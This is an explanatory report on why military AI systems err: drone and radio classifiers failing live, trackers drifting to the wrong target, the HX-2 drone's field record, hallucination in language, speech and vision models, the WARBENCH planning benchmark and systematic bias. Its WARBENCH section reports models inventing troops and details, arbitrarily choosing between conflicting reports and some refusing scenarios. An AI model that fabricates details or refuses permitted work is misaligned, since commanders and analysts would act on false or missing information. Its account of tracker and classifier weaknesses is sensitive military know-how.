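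Alla and colleagues built a system that detects small drones using a microphone, a camera and a radio receiver. They trained it on unaltered recordings and added noise only in the test. It was right 96.89% of the time on real recordings and 83.26% of the time when they added heavy noise to all three inputs at once, so its error rate rose from about one in 32 to one in six. They regard the lower figure as a worst case, but an enemy with a strong transmitter could produce more noise than they simulated.

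Radar pictures need their own tests. Fog hardly affects the wavelengths imaging radars normally use, but radar pictures look grainy even in perfect conditions because echoes from neighbouring points reinforce or cancel one another. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where its metal corners return the pulse. If the vehicle turns a few degrees, some points vanish and others appear, so a network that has learned to recognise a tank from some angles may not recognise it from others. A jammer that adds false echoes also adds bright points, which the network uses to recognise vehicles.

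### Radio-signal classifiers

A radio-signal classifier turns a received signal into features and scores in much the same way, and its accuracy depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio is measured in decibels (dB), where 0 dB means the signal and the noise are equally strong and each extra 10 dB makes the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise. Li and colleagues cite an older statistical method that detected drones only 40% of the time at 0 dB. Another reached 50% at 6 dB, where the signal is four times as strong as the noise, with the drone 200 metres away and no other transmitter interfering. In one of the datasets they used for their own detector, buildings alone changed the ratio by up to 20 dB, a factor of 100. An accuracy figure given without a signal-to-noise ratio is therefore little help in predicting performance under jamming.

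Farkas and colleagues give the clearest numbers on how much worse recognition models can perform on live signals than on recorded ones. They trained 18 networks, 16 of their own and two standard designs, to detect a small attack drone's video transmitter. On recorded signals, every network averaged at least 99% accuracy. They then tested each network on a live receiver, using 500 segments with a drone's transmitter on and 500 with it off. Six networks missed the drone in all 500 segments where it was transmitting, three raised the alarm on all 1,000 segments, and only three made no mistakes. MobileNetV2, a standard design about two thousand times larger than the smallest of the three that made no mistakes, fell from 100% accuracy on recordings to 54% live, where random guessing would score about 50%.

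This test involved no jammer. The most likely explanation for the failure is the training data, which came from one 20-second recording of a transmitter and a similar recording of the background. The researchers cut these recordings, less than a minute of radio in total, into pieces and made about 40,000 pictures from them by shifting, stretching and adding noise. The recorded test used held-out pieces of the same two recordings, whereas the live test used a different model of drone.

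One of the networks that always raised the alarm still gave higher scores to segments with a drone than to segments without one. But all 1,000 scores were above 0.71, the threshold that the researchers had chosen using recorded data. A new threshold could correct this. It could not help several of the networks that missed every drone, because their live scores did not separate the two groups at all.

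An older method that uses no neural network, and instead checks whether a signal repeats at regular intervals, got all 1,000 segments right. It took about 12 milliseconds per segment, compared with around half a millisecond for most of the networks. Farkas and colleagues had moved away from it because noise and distortion easily disrupt it, so its perfect score in a low-noise test does not show which method would still work under jamming.

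A new type of transmitter creates a different problem, the forced choice. Suppose a classifier knows five enemy radios and the enemy introduces a sixth. The new one gets the name of whichever known radio it resembles most, perhaps with high confidence. Adding a label for "other" helps only as far as the examples behind it go. In the drone test, "other" meant the background in one short recording. A network trained that way has learned what that background looked like, and an unfamiliar jammer may resemble the drone's signal more than it resembles the background. (Methods that try to recognise unfamiliar input and reject it belong among the remedies.)

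Knowing a signal's format can help correct some errors. Li and colleagues knew the exact bandwidth of the drones' identity broadcasts and a sequence that each broadcast contains, so their software searched for that sequence and moved low-confidence boxes back onto the signal. It then decoded the broadcasts with 97.30% accuracy. This method should work well against accidental interference from Wi-Fi, but an enemy could deceive it by transmitting the same sequence from a false drone, because the rules for these broadcasts require neither encryption nor authentication.

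### How a drone holds or loses its target

A detector processes each frame separately. A drone that homes on a target also needs a tracker, software that follows one chosen object from frame to frame. In a typical design, the pilot selects the target with a box, and the tracker stores the features inside it as a template. For each new frame, the tracker predicts the target's position from its recent movement, compares the template with the area around that position and moves the box to the best match. The autopilot uses the distance between the box and the centre of the picture to determine how far to turn.

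The lock holds while the target remains the best match and the similarity stays above a set limit. Smoke, a tree or a sharp turn can push the similarity below the limit and break the lock. The tracker may then search a wider area or use the detector to find the target again. The drone has little time for this, because at 220 km/h it flies the last 500 metres in about eight seconds.

A lock can also pass to the wrong object without breaking. The target grows tenfold in the picture as the drone approaches from 500 metres to 50, so the tracker has to keep updating its template. Suppose the newest picture makes up 10% of the template at each update, and the template updates every frame. After 30 frames, or one second of video, only 4% of the original template remains (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If a tank drives behind a parked van and the box stops on the van, a second later the template consists almost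 entirely of the van's image. The similarity score is then high, so the tracker stays locked on the van and the drone flies at it. A slower update would make this less likely, but the template might then fail to keep up with the real target as it grows in the picture.

Cluttered scenes make such errors more likely. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of thermal video in which pedestrians, vehicles and other moving objects surround small drones. The best tracker scored 35.92% on it, compared with 67.69% on an earlier set with simpler scenes. The trackers followed drones from the ground, so these figures are not failure rates for a drone diving at a vehicle.

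### The mixed record of the HX-2

The HX-2, a 12 kg attack drone from the German company Helsing, has an unusually public record of both success and failure. According to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, the drone can find its position without satellites by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with a stored map, and software tracks the target during the final approach. Rozouvan reported in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK* that Helsing originally claimed the onboard AI made the drone "immune" to electronic warfare.

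Only 25% of the HX-2 drones launched successfully in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment, according to Kyiv Post's account of a January 2026 Bloomberg report. Bloomberg cited a German Defence Ministry presentation from November 2025 and people familiar with the matter. The presentation also listed three missing AI functions: guidance on the way to the target, guidance during the final approach and visual target acquisition. Kutielieva and Balachuk write in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the drones' links with their operators.

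The 36% hit rate, or five hits in 14 attempts, comes from a different document, a Ukrainian one sent to the German ministry. The German newspaper WELT learned of the document, and Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, relayed the newspaper's report in an article titled *WELT*. The newspaper mostly blamed the system itself, not Russian air defences, citing unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres.

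Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied that the HX-2 often failed at take-off. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the document, Kyiv Post reports. Helsing also argued that only a low double-digit number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable statistics, according to Yeni Akit's *Türkiye'den TB2 SİHA almaları gündeme gelmişti! Kendi İHA'ları resmen çuvalladı*. It pointed instead to hit rates near 100% in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

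A trial with the US Army in Lithuania in May 2026 went far better. Axios reported in *U.S. troops test German-made Helsing attack drones in Europe* (2026) that 17 drones made 15 successful engagements and had two near misses, figures that Litnarovych relays in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*. A Helsing representative confirmed that the trial was a success. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said users had told him that the drone could find and track targets with its onboard vision and fly under jamming.

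Miller's remark does not establish that a jammer was active on all 17 flights, but razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* reports that one was. Without details of the type and strength of the jamming on each flight, the 15 hits are better evidence that the drone can hit targets in an exercise than that jamming does not affect it.

Most of the front-line trouble is not evidence about how well a recognition model works. Militarnyi reports that sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical faults in the catapult, which occur before the drone has to identify anything. A severed link is a radio failure. If the final guidance software was not installed, the drone had no onboard AI to take over when the link failed. That is a serious shortcoming in a product sold on that ability, but it is not evidence of how accurate the software would have been.

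The 36% hit rate is harder to classify. Unstable video and awkward controls are faults in the radio link and the interface. "Limited target acquisition" might refer to a weak recognition model, a poor camera or the absence of the software. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the 14 attempts involved the same version as the drones in the ministry's presentation.

The Lithuanian trial is more direct evidence about the AI, because users reported that the onboard vision worked. But the published total combines strikes that relied on the tracker with strikes that a pilot guided to the end. A fair test of the AI would compare the same drones against the same targets with the software on and off, both with and without jamming.

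The samples are small, but chance alone probably does not explain the difference. If each flight were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would be about 16% to 61% for five hits in 14 flights, and about 66% to 97% for 15 in 17. Different crews, targets, software versions or jammers could each explain the difference.

More favourable claims followed in the autumn. Helsing said the HX-2 achieved a "100% strike rate" over three weeks of tests in Portugal, including against moving targets, while jamming completely blocked satellite navigation (Rozouvan, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, 2026). This result is evidence more about the camera navigation than about how the drone copes with a jammed control link, and Helsing did not say how many shots it took. An industry source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had flown thousands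 of missions with the drone since October 2025. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express cautioned that such claims are hard to verify independently, according to Channel 24's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*.

In November the HX-2 also passed live-fire trials in which the German armed forces tested whether it could reliably hit designated targets and whether its warhead worked. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reports that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate.

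## Why generative models invent when evidence is missing or contradictory

When the picture is bad, a generative model can repeat a wrong label and also invent a crew, a regiment and a direction of travel, because the way it produces text does not require each word to be based on something in the input.

### One token at a time

A language model, the kind of generative model that writes text, works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability it gives to each possible next token depends on all the text so far, including its instructions and the documents. The probability of a complete text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a relation that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states in logarithms:

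P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₘ are the tokens, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a model has written "The vehicle at the junction is a" in a summary for the duty officer, and gives "lorry" a probability of 0.86 and "rocket launcher" 0.14, treating each as one token for simplicity. If the software always picks the most likely token, it writes "lorry" every time. If it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, on average 86 reports in 100 will contain "lorry" and 14 "rocket launcher". Either way, the officer sees only the chosen term, without its probability.

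The chosen word then affects every later word. Reports about launchers often mention tubes, so once the text contains "rocket launcher", "with its tubes raised" becomes a likely continuation, even if no sensor recorded any tubes. The invented sentence in the road junction example could arise this way.

### Falling back on what was common

During training, the model predicts the next token in billions of passages and receives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.15 for a probability of 0.86 and 1.97 for a probability of 0.14. Over many passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows that kind of input. Those frequencies depend heavily on the input when it is clear, but when it is almost pure noise, they are close to the overall frequencies in the training data, which statisticians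 call the prior.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the vehicle is a launcher than if it is a lorry. If 10% of the vehicles in the training reports were launchers and the rest were lorries, the prior odds of a launcher are 1 to 9.

| Picture | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a launcher | Probability of a launcher |
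|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| Degraded by jamming | 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| None | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

"Lorry" had a probability of 90% before the degraded picture arrived and is still the best guess afterwards, at 86%, so the picture has contributed almost nothing. The report may still state that a lorry is parked at the junction, in the same words as if a clear picture had shown one.

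The guess would be reasonable if the mix of vehicles at the junction matched the training data, but an enemy may have hidden launchers among civilian lorries. Language models only approximate Bayes' rule, so the rule predicts the direction in which they will err as the evidence weakens, but not exactly how far.

### Why guessing survives further training

Developers train models further after this first stage, partly to reduce hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why false statements arise in the first stage and why the later stages fail to remove them.

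The first part of their argument compares writing with a true-or-false test. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures one form of miscalibration, which is usually small after the first stage. In other words, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will write false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

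Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern connects a person to a date and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. A radio call sign or a battalion commander's name is similarly hard to infer from a pattern.

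The second part of the argument is that grading rewards guessing. Of ten prominent language model tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 14% chance of being right earns 0.14 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

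Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the value of t in the question. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 90% it would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

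The answer "lorry", with an 86% chance of being right, passes this test with an expected score of 0.44. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 and the expected score falls to −0.40, so the model should report that it cannot identify the vehicle. The right threshold depends on how much harm overlooking a launcher would do, which the company that trained the model cannot know.

### Objections, and tests of abstention

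A penalty for guessing works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an incorrect answer may repeat a common human misconception rather than come from a random guess. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer will still give it if the threshold for answering is 75%. The same would happen if the recognition model had already passed it the label "rocket launcher" as fact.

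The 2023 paper and OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the later work, reach different but compatible conclusions about whether hallucination is inevitable. The 2023 paper argues that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions, but its mathematical result applies to a model that imitates its training text. OpenAI's summary says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. A database of answers that returned "I don't know" to every other question would be of little use for writing a situation report, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would never hallucinate.

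The peer-reviewed version of the grading argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds experiments. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers instructed both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower score in the first test had come from declining to answer.

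In February 2026 the researchers told four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how each answer would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they still overestimated how often they were right. With a penalty of 1 point, stating the rule in advance raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" all 4,326 times.

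These results show that ordinary scoring favours the less cautious of two models, but they do not measure how much of today's hallucination comes from that incentive. The researchers also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold.

SimpleQA tests recall, whereas a military summariser works from documents. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a closer test with 50 questions, including some with conflicting evidence. A plain instruction to abstain eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but it also led both models to decline 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still gave unsupported answers to three of the 50 questions (6%) and had trouble with the conflicting evidence. The test was small and the models are old, but the results suggest that an instruction that takes little effort to add can help.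 A force that rents a commercial model and cannot retrain it could also use a similar approach described in *I-CALM* (2026), in which the prompt states how answering and abstaining are scored.

### Speech recognisers that write sentences from noise

A speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper is also a generative model. It converts sound into numbers, then writes the transcript one token at a time. When the sound contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so any word Whisper writes is a hallucination.

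Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 non-speech clips, including animal sounds, machinery, artificial noise and silence. It produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of that text, and "subtitles by the amara org community" also appeared hundreds of times. Whisper was trained on video transcripts, where those phrases are common, and it produced them when there was no speech to constrain its output.

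The sound itself had little influence on the words Whisper produced. When 200 clips were cut or repeated to set lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. In most cases, the same clip produced different text when its length changed.

Noise around real speech can also cause hallucinations. The researchers took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, each about ten seconds long, and added other sounds before them, after them or both. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of cases with one second of added sound and in 44.5% with thirty seconds. About three-quarters of the faulty transcripts contained loops, in which Whisper repeated a fragment over and over, so a reader would notice many of them. Silence had a similar effect, which matters for radio because a channel may be quiet for minutes between messages.

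In another test, the hallucination rate fell from 21.3% to 0.2% when a speech detector, Silero, first removed the parts without speech. This fits the explanation that missing speech caused the hallucinations. But the method depends on the detector recognising noise, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that version 5 of Silero was right on only 61% of clips in a collection of everyday sounds.

Error rates on ordinary speech are much lower. A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper transcripts, and 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Rates were higher in recordings with long pauses or weak voices.

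None of these recordings came from a jammed military radio. An analyst who reads only the transcript can't hear the static from which an operator would know that the message is lost. "Thanks for watching" would look out of place in an intelligence file, but a recogniser trained on military traffic might instead produce a common military phrase such as "enemy vehicles moving north", which would look normal there.

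### Objects and details that the camera never recorded

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) asked several of them yes-or-no questions about objects in everyday photographs. The scores for one model, InstructBLIP, imply that it answered "yes" for 18% of absent objects chosen at random. The figure rose to 30% for absent objects that were common in the whole collection, and to 51% for those that usually appear alongside something in the picture. A picture of a dining table might lead to a "yes" for a chair that isn't there. In a military picture, a radar mast and a row of crates might lead to a "yes" for an absent launcher.

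Those photographs were clear, but Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, added increasing noise to a picture that included a black banana and asked a model about its colour. As the noise increased, the model's probability for "black" fell and its probability for "yellow" rose, because bananas in the training data are usually yellow. The researchers then used the noisy picture to estimate the model's prior expectation and reduced its influence on the answer for the clean picture. This raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, another 2023 model, from 83.3% to 87.7% on questions about randomly chosen objects, so the prior expectation had caused some of its mistakes. These percentages are a poor guide to current military systems, because vision-language models have improved much since 2023 and artificial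 noise differs from the distortion caused by a damaged video link.

Image enhancement has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Suppose software enlarges a picture to four times its width and height. Each original pixel becomes 16, and if that pixel recorded the average brightness of its patch, it fixes only one of the 16 values needed. The other 15 must come from neighbouring pixels or from what the software learned in training. The software could therefore give the pipe on the lorry, which is one pixel thick after the frame has shrunk, the straight seams and end caps of a launch tube.

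PULSE, a research program that Menon, Damian and colleagues published in 2020, is an extreme case. It turns a face of 16 × 16 pixels into one of 1024 × 1024, or 4,096 output pixels for every input pixel. It searches the output of a face generator for a sharp face that matches the input when shrunk. That June, a user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. The developers acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than others. The program checked only that the new face matched the pixelated one when shrunk, and many different faces would have passed that check.

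In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) describe a similar effect in medicine. They trained software to convert one type of brain scan into another. When the target scans in training showed only healthy brains, the software removed tumours from the scans it converted. When the target scans showed only brains with tumours, it added tumours to healthy brains. An analyst who receives only the enhanced picture of a vehicle, like a doctor who receives only the converted scan, would struggle to tell which parts are invented, because they are as sharp as the real ones.

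### WARBENCH: missing and contradictory reports

One use that Johansson and Riihonen discussed with Copilot was situation reports that combine satellite images, intelligence and social media, sources that often disagree. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models plan from this kind of material. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models to act as the tactical commander.

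Three of the models were the leading commercial ones at the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large models with published weights (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick), and three were small enough for a laptop (Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B). GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded every plan using checklists that experts in military law had helped write. Each judge could give a plan 3 points for choosing the right targets, 3 for allocating forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting friendly troops. A plan's decision quality is the average of the three judges' totals, divided by 10.

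With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.84. The small models scored between 0.17 and 0.22. Every model did worse in cities and mountains than in open country, and worse when one side greatly outnumbered the other.

Li and colleagues then deleted a share of the sentences in each scenario. Opus scored 0.82 with 20% of them missing, 0.74 with 40% and 0.52 with 60%. When they read the plans, they found that models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification as information disappeared, and instead relied on whatever simple facts remained. If a scenario still gave the troop numbers but not the terrain or the position of civilians, a plan might only compare the troop numbers.

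Contradictory reports did more damage. When the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, Opus fell from 0.84 to 0.48, against 0.74 with 40% of sentences missing. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06. (The paper's conclusion puts the collapse at 40% degradation, which fits the contradictory reports. With missing sentences, the steep fall came between 40% and 60%.)

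Under Bayes' rule, if one report multiplies the odds of a launcher by 20 and an equally credible report divides them by 20, the two cancel and the probability returns to the prior of 10%. A sound summary would then show the officer that the sources disagree. According to Li and colleagues, the models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and ignore the other.

Models also invented details when no information was missing. In one scenario, rebels held a six-storey building next to a crowded hospital during a dust storm, and the government side had 400 infantrymen and 18 tank shells. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan used 250 of the infantrymen as 125 pairs of snipers, although the scenario listed no snipers. The plan relied on convincing the rebels that attack helicopters were coming, even though it acknowledged that the storm had grounded them. It also called for protecting the hospital but ordered the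 snipers to shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles, which Li and colleagues judged likely to cause mass casualties at the hospital.

The judges also checked whether each plan complied with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit methods of war. Opus complied in 92.0% of the legal tests and Llama-3.2-3B in 31.0%. Models that mentioned the relevant legal limits more often also broke them less often. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more scenarios than Opus (18.4% compared with 8.1%) but complied less often, so refusing to answer was not a sign of better judgement. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union.

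Five of the models have a mode that writes out intermediate reasoning before answering. On average, it raised decision quality by only 0.02 and legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning often included an explicit check, such as whether the target was a protected site. They suggest an alternative that uses less computation, which is to instruct the model to list three legal constraints before recommending anything.

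### How far the WARBENCH results carry

WARBENCH has the flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticise in other tests. A model earns none of the ten points for declining or for asking for another drone pass, and the sample prompt instructs it to draft a detailed plan. The results are therefore weak evidence that these models would not ask for clarification if invited to. The scores may also exaggerate the effect of missing sentences. If the judges used the original checklists for the shortened scenarios, a plan would lose points for not protecting a hospital that the shortened text did not mention.

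Deleting sentences at random also differs from jamming, because an enemy chooses where the gaps fall. The contradictory reports are closer to spoofing and deception, though in the test they arrived as readable text.

All three judges were among the nine models tested. A judge might favour its own writing style, which makes small differences between models unreliable. This matters less for the fall from 0.84 to 0.52, because the same judges scored the same model each time. Using the checklists, the three judges agreed with human experts on legal violations in 85% to 93% of 27 sampled scenarios. The researchers tested the models in January and February 2026, and newer versions of the leading ones have appeared since. These may well score higher, but that would not show whether their scores fall less when reports conflict.

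### Edge models and compression

An edge model has to fit into the memory of a small computer, so engineers often compress it by storing each weight less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Li and colleagues ran the three small models on a gaming laptop with 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights, and each cell in the table gives the results in that order.

| Model | Decision quality | Legal compliance (%) | Average time (seconds) |
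|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22, 0.18, 0.12 | 35.0, 23.5, 12.0 | 28.5, 22.1, 18.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19, 0.18, 0.15 | 38.5, 27.0, 14.5 | 31.2, 24.5, 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17, 0.15, 0.10 | 31.0, 19.0, 7.5 | 26.8, 20.4, 17.1 |

Compression to 4 bits reduced decision quality by between a fifth and almost half, and legal compliance by between 62% and 76%. Each model lost about 12 percentage points of compliance at each step, which looks more like a steady decline than the sharp drop at 4 bits that Li and colleagues describe.

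The researchers also set a limit of 5 seconds for a complete answer. The uncompressed models almost never met it, and the 4-bit models met it in fewer than 15% of the scenarios. Five seconds is very little time for a detailed written plan, but a one-line warning needs far fewer tokens, so a small model might produce one in time.

Other studies find much smaller losses from compression. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the same 4-bit format. Its 4-bit models averaged 53.1% on a test of general knowledge and the 16-bit versions 53.0%, although the researchers had trained both further, which can repair some of the damage. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) found that 8-bit compression usually reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models by 1% to 3%, and that a 4-bit method did about as well. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and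 colleagues, 2024) tested ethics, fairness and other kinds of trustworthiness. Its 4-bit models largely kept the originals' behaviour, but 3-bit compression made them much less trustworthy.

Differences in model size and task could help explain why WARBENCH found such large losses, even at 8 bits, where those three studies found little. The models in those studies had at least 7 billion weights, against about 3 to 4 billion in WARBENCH, and smaller models may tolerate less loss of precision. A multiple-choice question also needs only one correct token, while a battle plan needs hundreds, and a small error early in the plan can affect everything after it.

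The small models were failing before compression. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.7 out of 10 at full precision and broke the law in 69% of the legal tests, so a force that gave it more memory would still have a model unfit for planning. A test of how compression affects a usable edge model would have to start with one that passes at 16 bits.

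## Systematic bias: errors that lean the same way

A systematic bias recurs under similar conditions, whereas a generative model may invent a launcher crew in one report and leave it out of the next.

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an August 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines one kind of bias, unintended leanings for or against groups of people that are systemic and unfair. Mistaking a steel pipe for a launch tube would fall outside that definition, although the causes are much the same. SIPRI drew on published research, five interviews and a workshop with 15 experts. Most of the report's military examples are hypothetical, so they show how bias could cause harm but not how often it does.

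### Where bias enters

Training data can leave out people, places or vehicles. SIPRI warns that a model never trained on pictures of people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them, and a planner will then count too few civilians near a target. The undercount can grow during a war, because the share of people with disabilities may rise from about 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30%. Software that estimates civilian presence from phone activity would similarly undercount a village where few people have phones.

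Labels can also be biased. Where fighters wear no uniforms, developers often rely on a proxy, an indirect sign of the thing they want to detect. If they label groups of young men with weapons as enemy fighters, the model may give the same label to a hunting party. The workshop also discussed a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, which held its fire when it detected raised arms. It would miss the other gestures that people in some cultures use to surrender. Training on more pictures labelled the same way would reinforce these errors.

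A third source of bias is the penalty that training assigns to each kind of error. Suppose developers penalise a missed launcher ten times as heavily as a false alarm. If the chance that a vehicle is a launcher is p, the expected penalty is 10p for answering "lorry" and 1 − p for answering "launcher". The model therefore minimises its expected penalty by answering "launcher" whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%, so it mislabels every lorry that looks 10% likely to be a launcher. That may be sensible for a system that warns troops to take cover, but the same model would give a strike planner far too many targets.

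Bias can also develop while a system is in use. SIPRI notes that systems that learn from their users' choices can take on one person's preferences. If an analyst mostly opens reports about the northern road, the software may rank those reports higher, and he will see less and less about the southern one.

These sources of bias matter legally because a repeated error is easier to foresee than a one-off error. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians. SIPRI argues that negligence may be enough to breach this duty, so a force could be at fault for a bias it did not intend but should have anticipated. Collecting better data has a drawback, since a data set that represents the local population may require more surveillance of that population.

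### Asking a system to confirm a suspicion

Suppose the duty officer suspects that a rocket unit is hiding in the valley and asks a decision support system for evidence of one. The search returns entries that fit her suspicion and leaves out those that don't. In a large enough database, some entries will fit by chance. If one page in a million matched her query by chance, Maven's daily intake of 6 million pages would produce six matches even if there were no rocket unit in the valley.

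The matches may also share one source. For example, a patrol hears an engine and writes a note. A situation report repeats the note, an intelligence summary cites the report, a map entry links to the summary, and a generative model includes the map entry in a briefing. The officer now has five items that all depend on the same engine noise.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can distort her judgement. If the prior odds of a rocket unit are 1 to 9 and the patrol's note multiplies them by 4, the new odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If she treats the five items as independent, she multiplies the odds by 4 five times, or by 1,024, and calculates a probability of over 99%.

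Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. SIPRI describes it, along with automation bias, as a "risk magnifier", because it can lead people to rely too much on a biased recommendation. Its experts recommend cross-checking the system's output with other sources. Cross-checking works only if the other sources did not get their information from the first one, which is seldom obvious from a list of search results.

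### Why copies of one model do not check each other

Ten drones with the same model can mislead in much the same way as five copies of one note. Suppose n judgements each have variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter, and any two have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the average is

[n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

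The first term in the brackets comes from the n judgements, and the second from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing each with another. With ten judgements, the variance falls to 10% of s² when r = 0, but only to 55% when r = 0.5. Ten judgements with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (1/0.55), and adding more copies cannot bring the variance below 50% of s².

The formula covers only scatter. A bias b that all the judgements share adds b² to the average squared error, whatever n is. Suppose drones count the vehicles in a column of 40. Each count has a standard deviation of 6 (s² = 36), and the model also counts towed trailers as vehicles, which adds an average of 8 to each count.

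| Counts averaged | Correlation | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10.0 vehicles |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.2 vehicles |
| 10 | 0 | 8.2 vehicles |
| 1,000 | 0 | 8.0 vehicles |

The thousand drones would agree almost perfectly on 48 vehicles. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real value would depend on how much the drones share besides the model, such as weather and camera angle.

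The same problem could lead a coalition to attack its own side. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, describes a hypothetical ally that uses the Soviet-designed T-72 tank. If every T-72 in the training data belongs to the enemy, the model may label the ally's tank hostile with 89% confidence. Every unit with that model would make the same mistake, so a second unit's "hostile" label would add almost no evidence.

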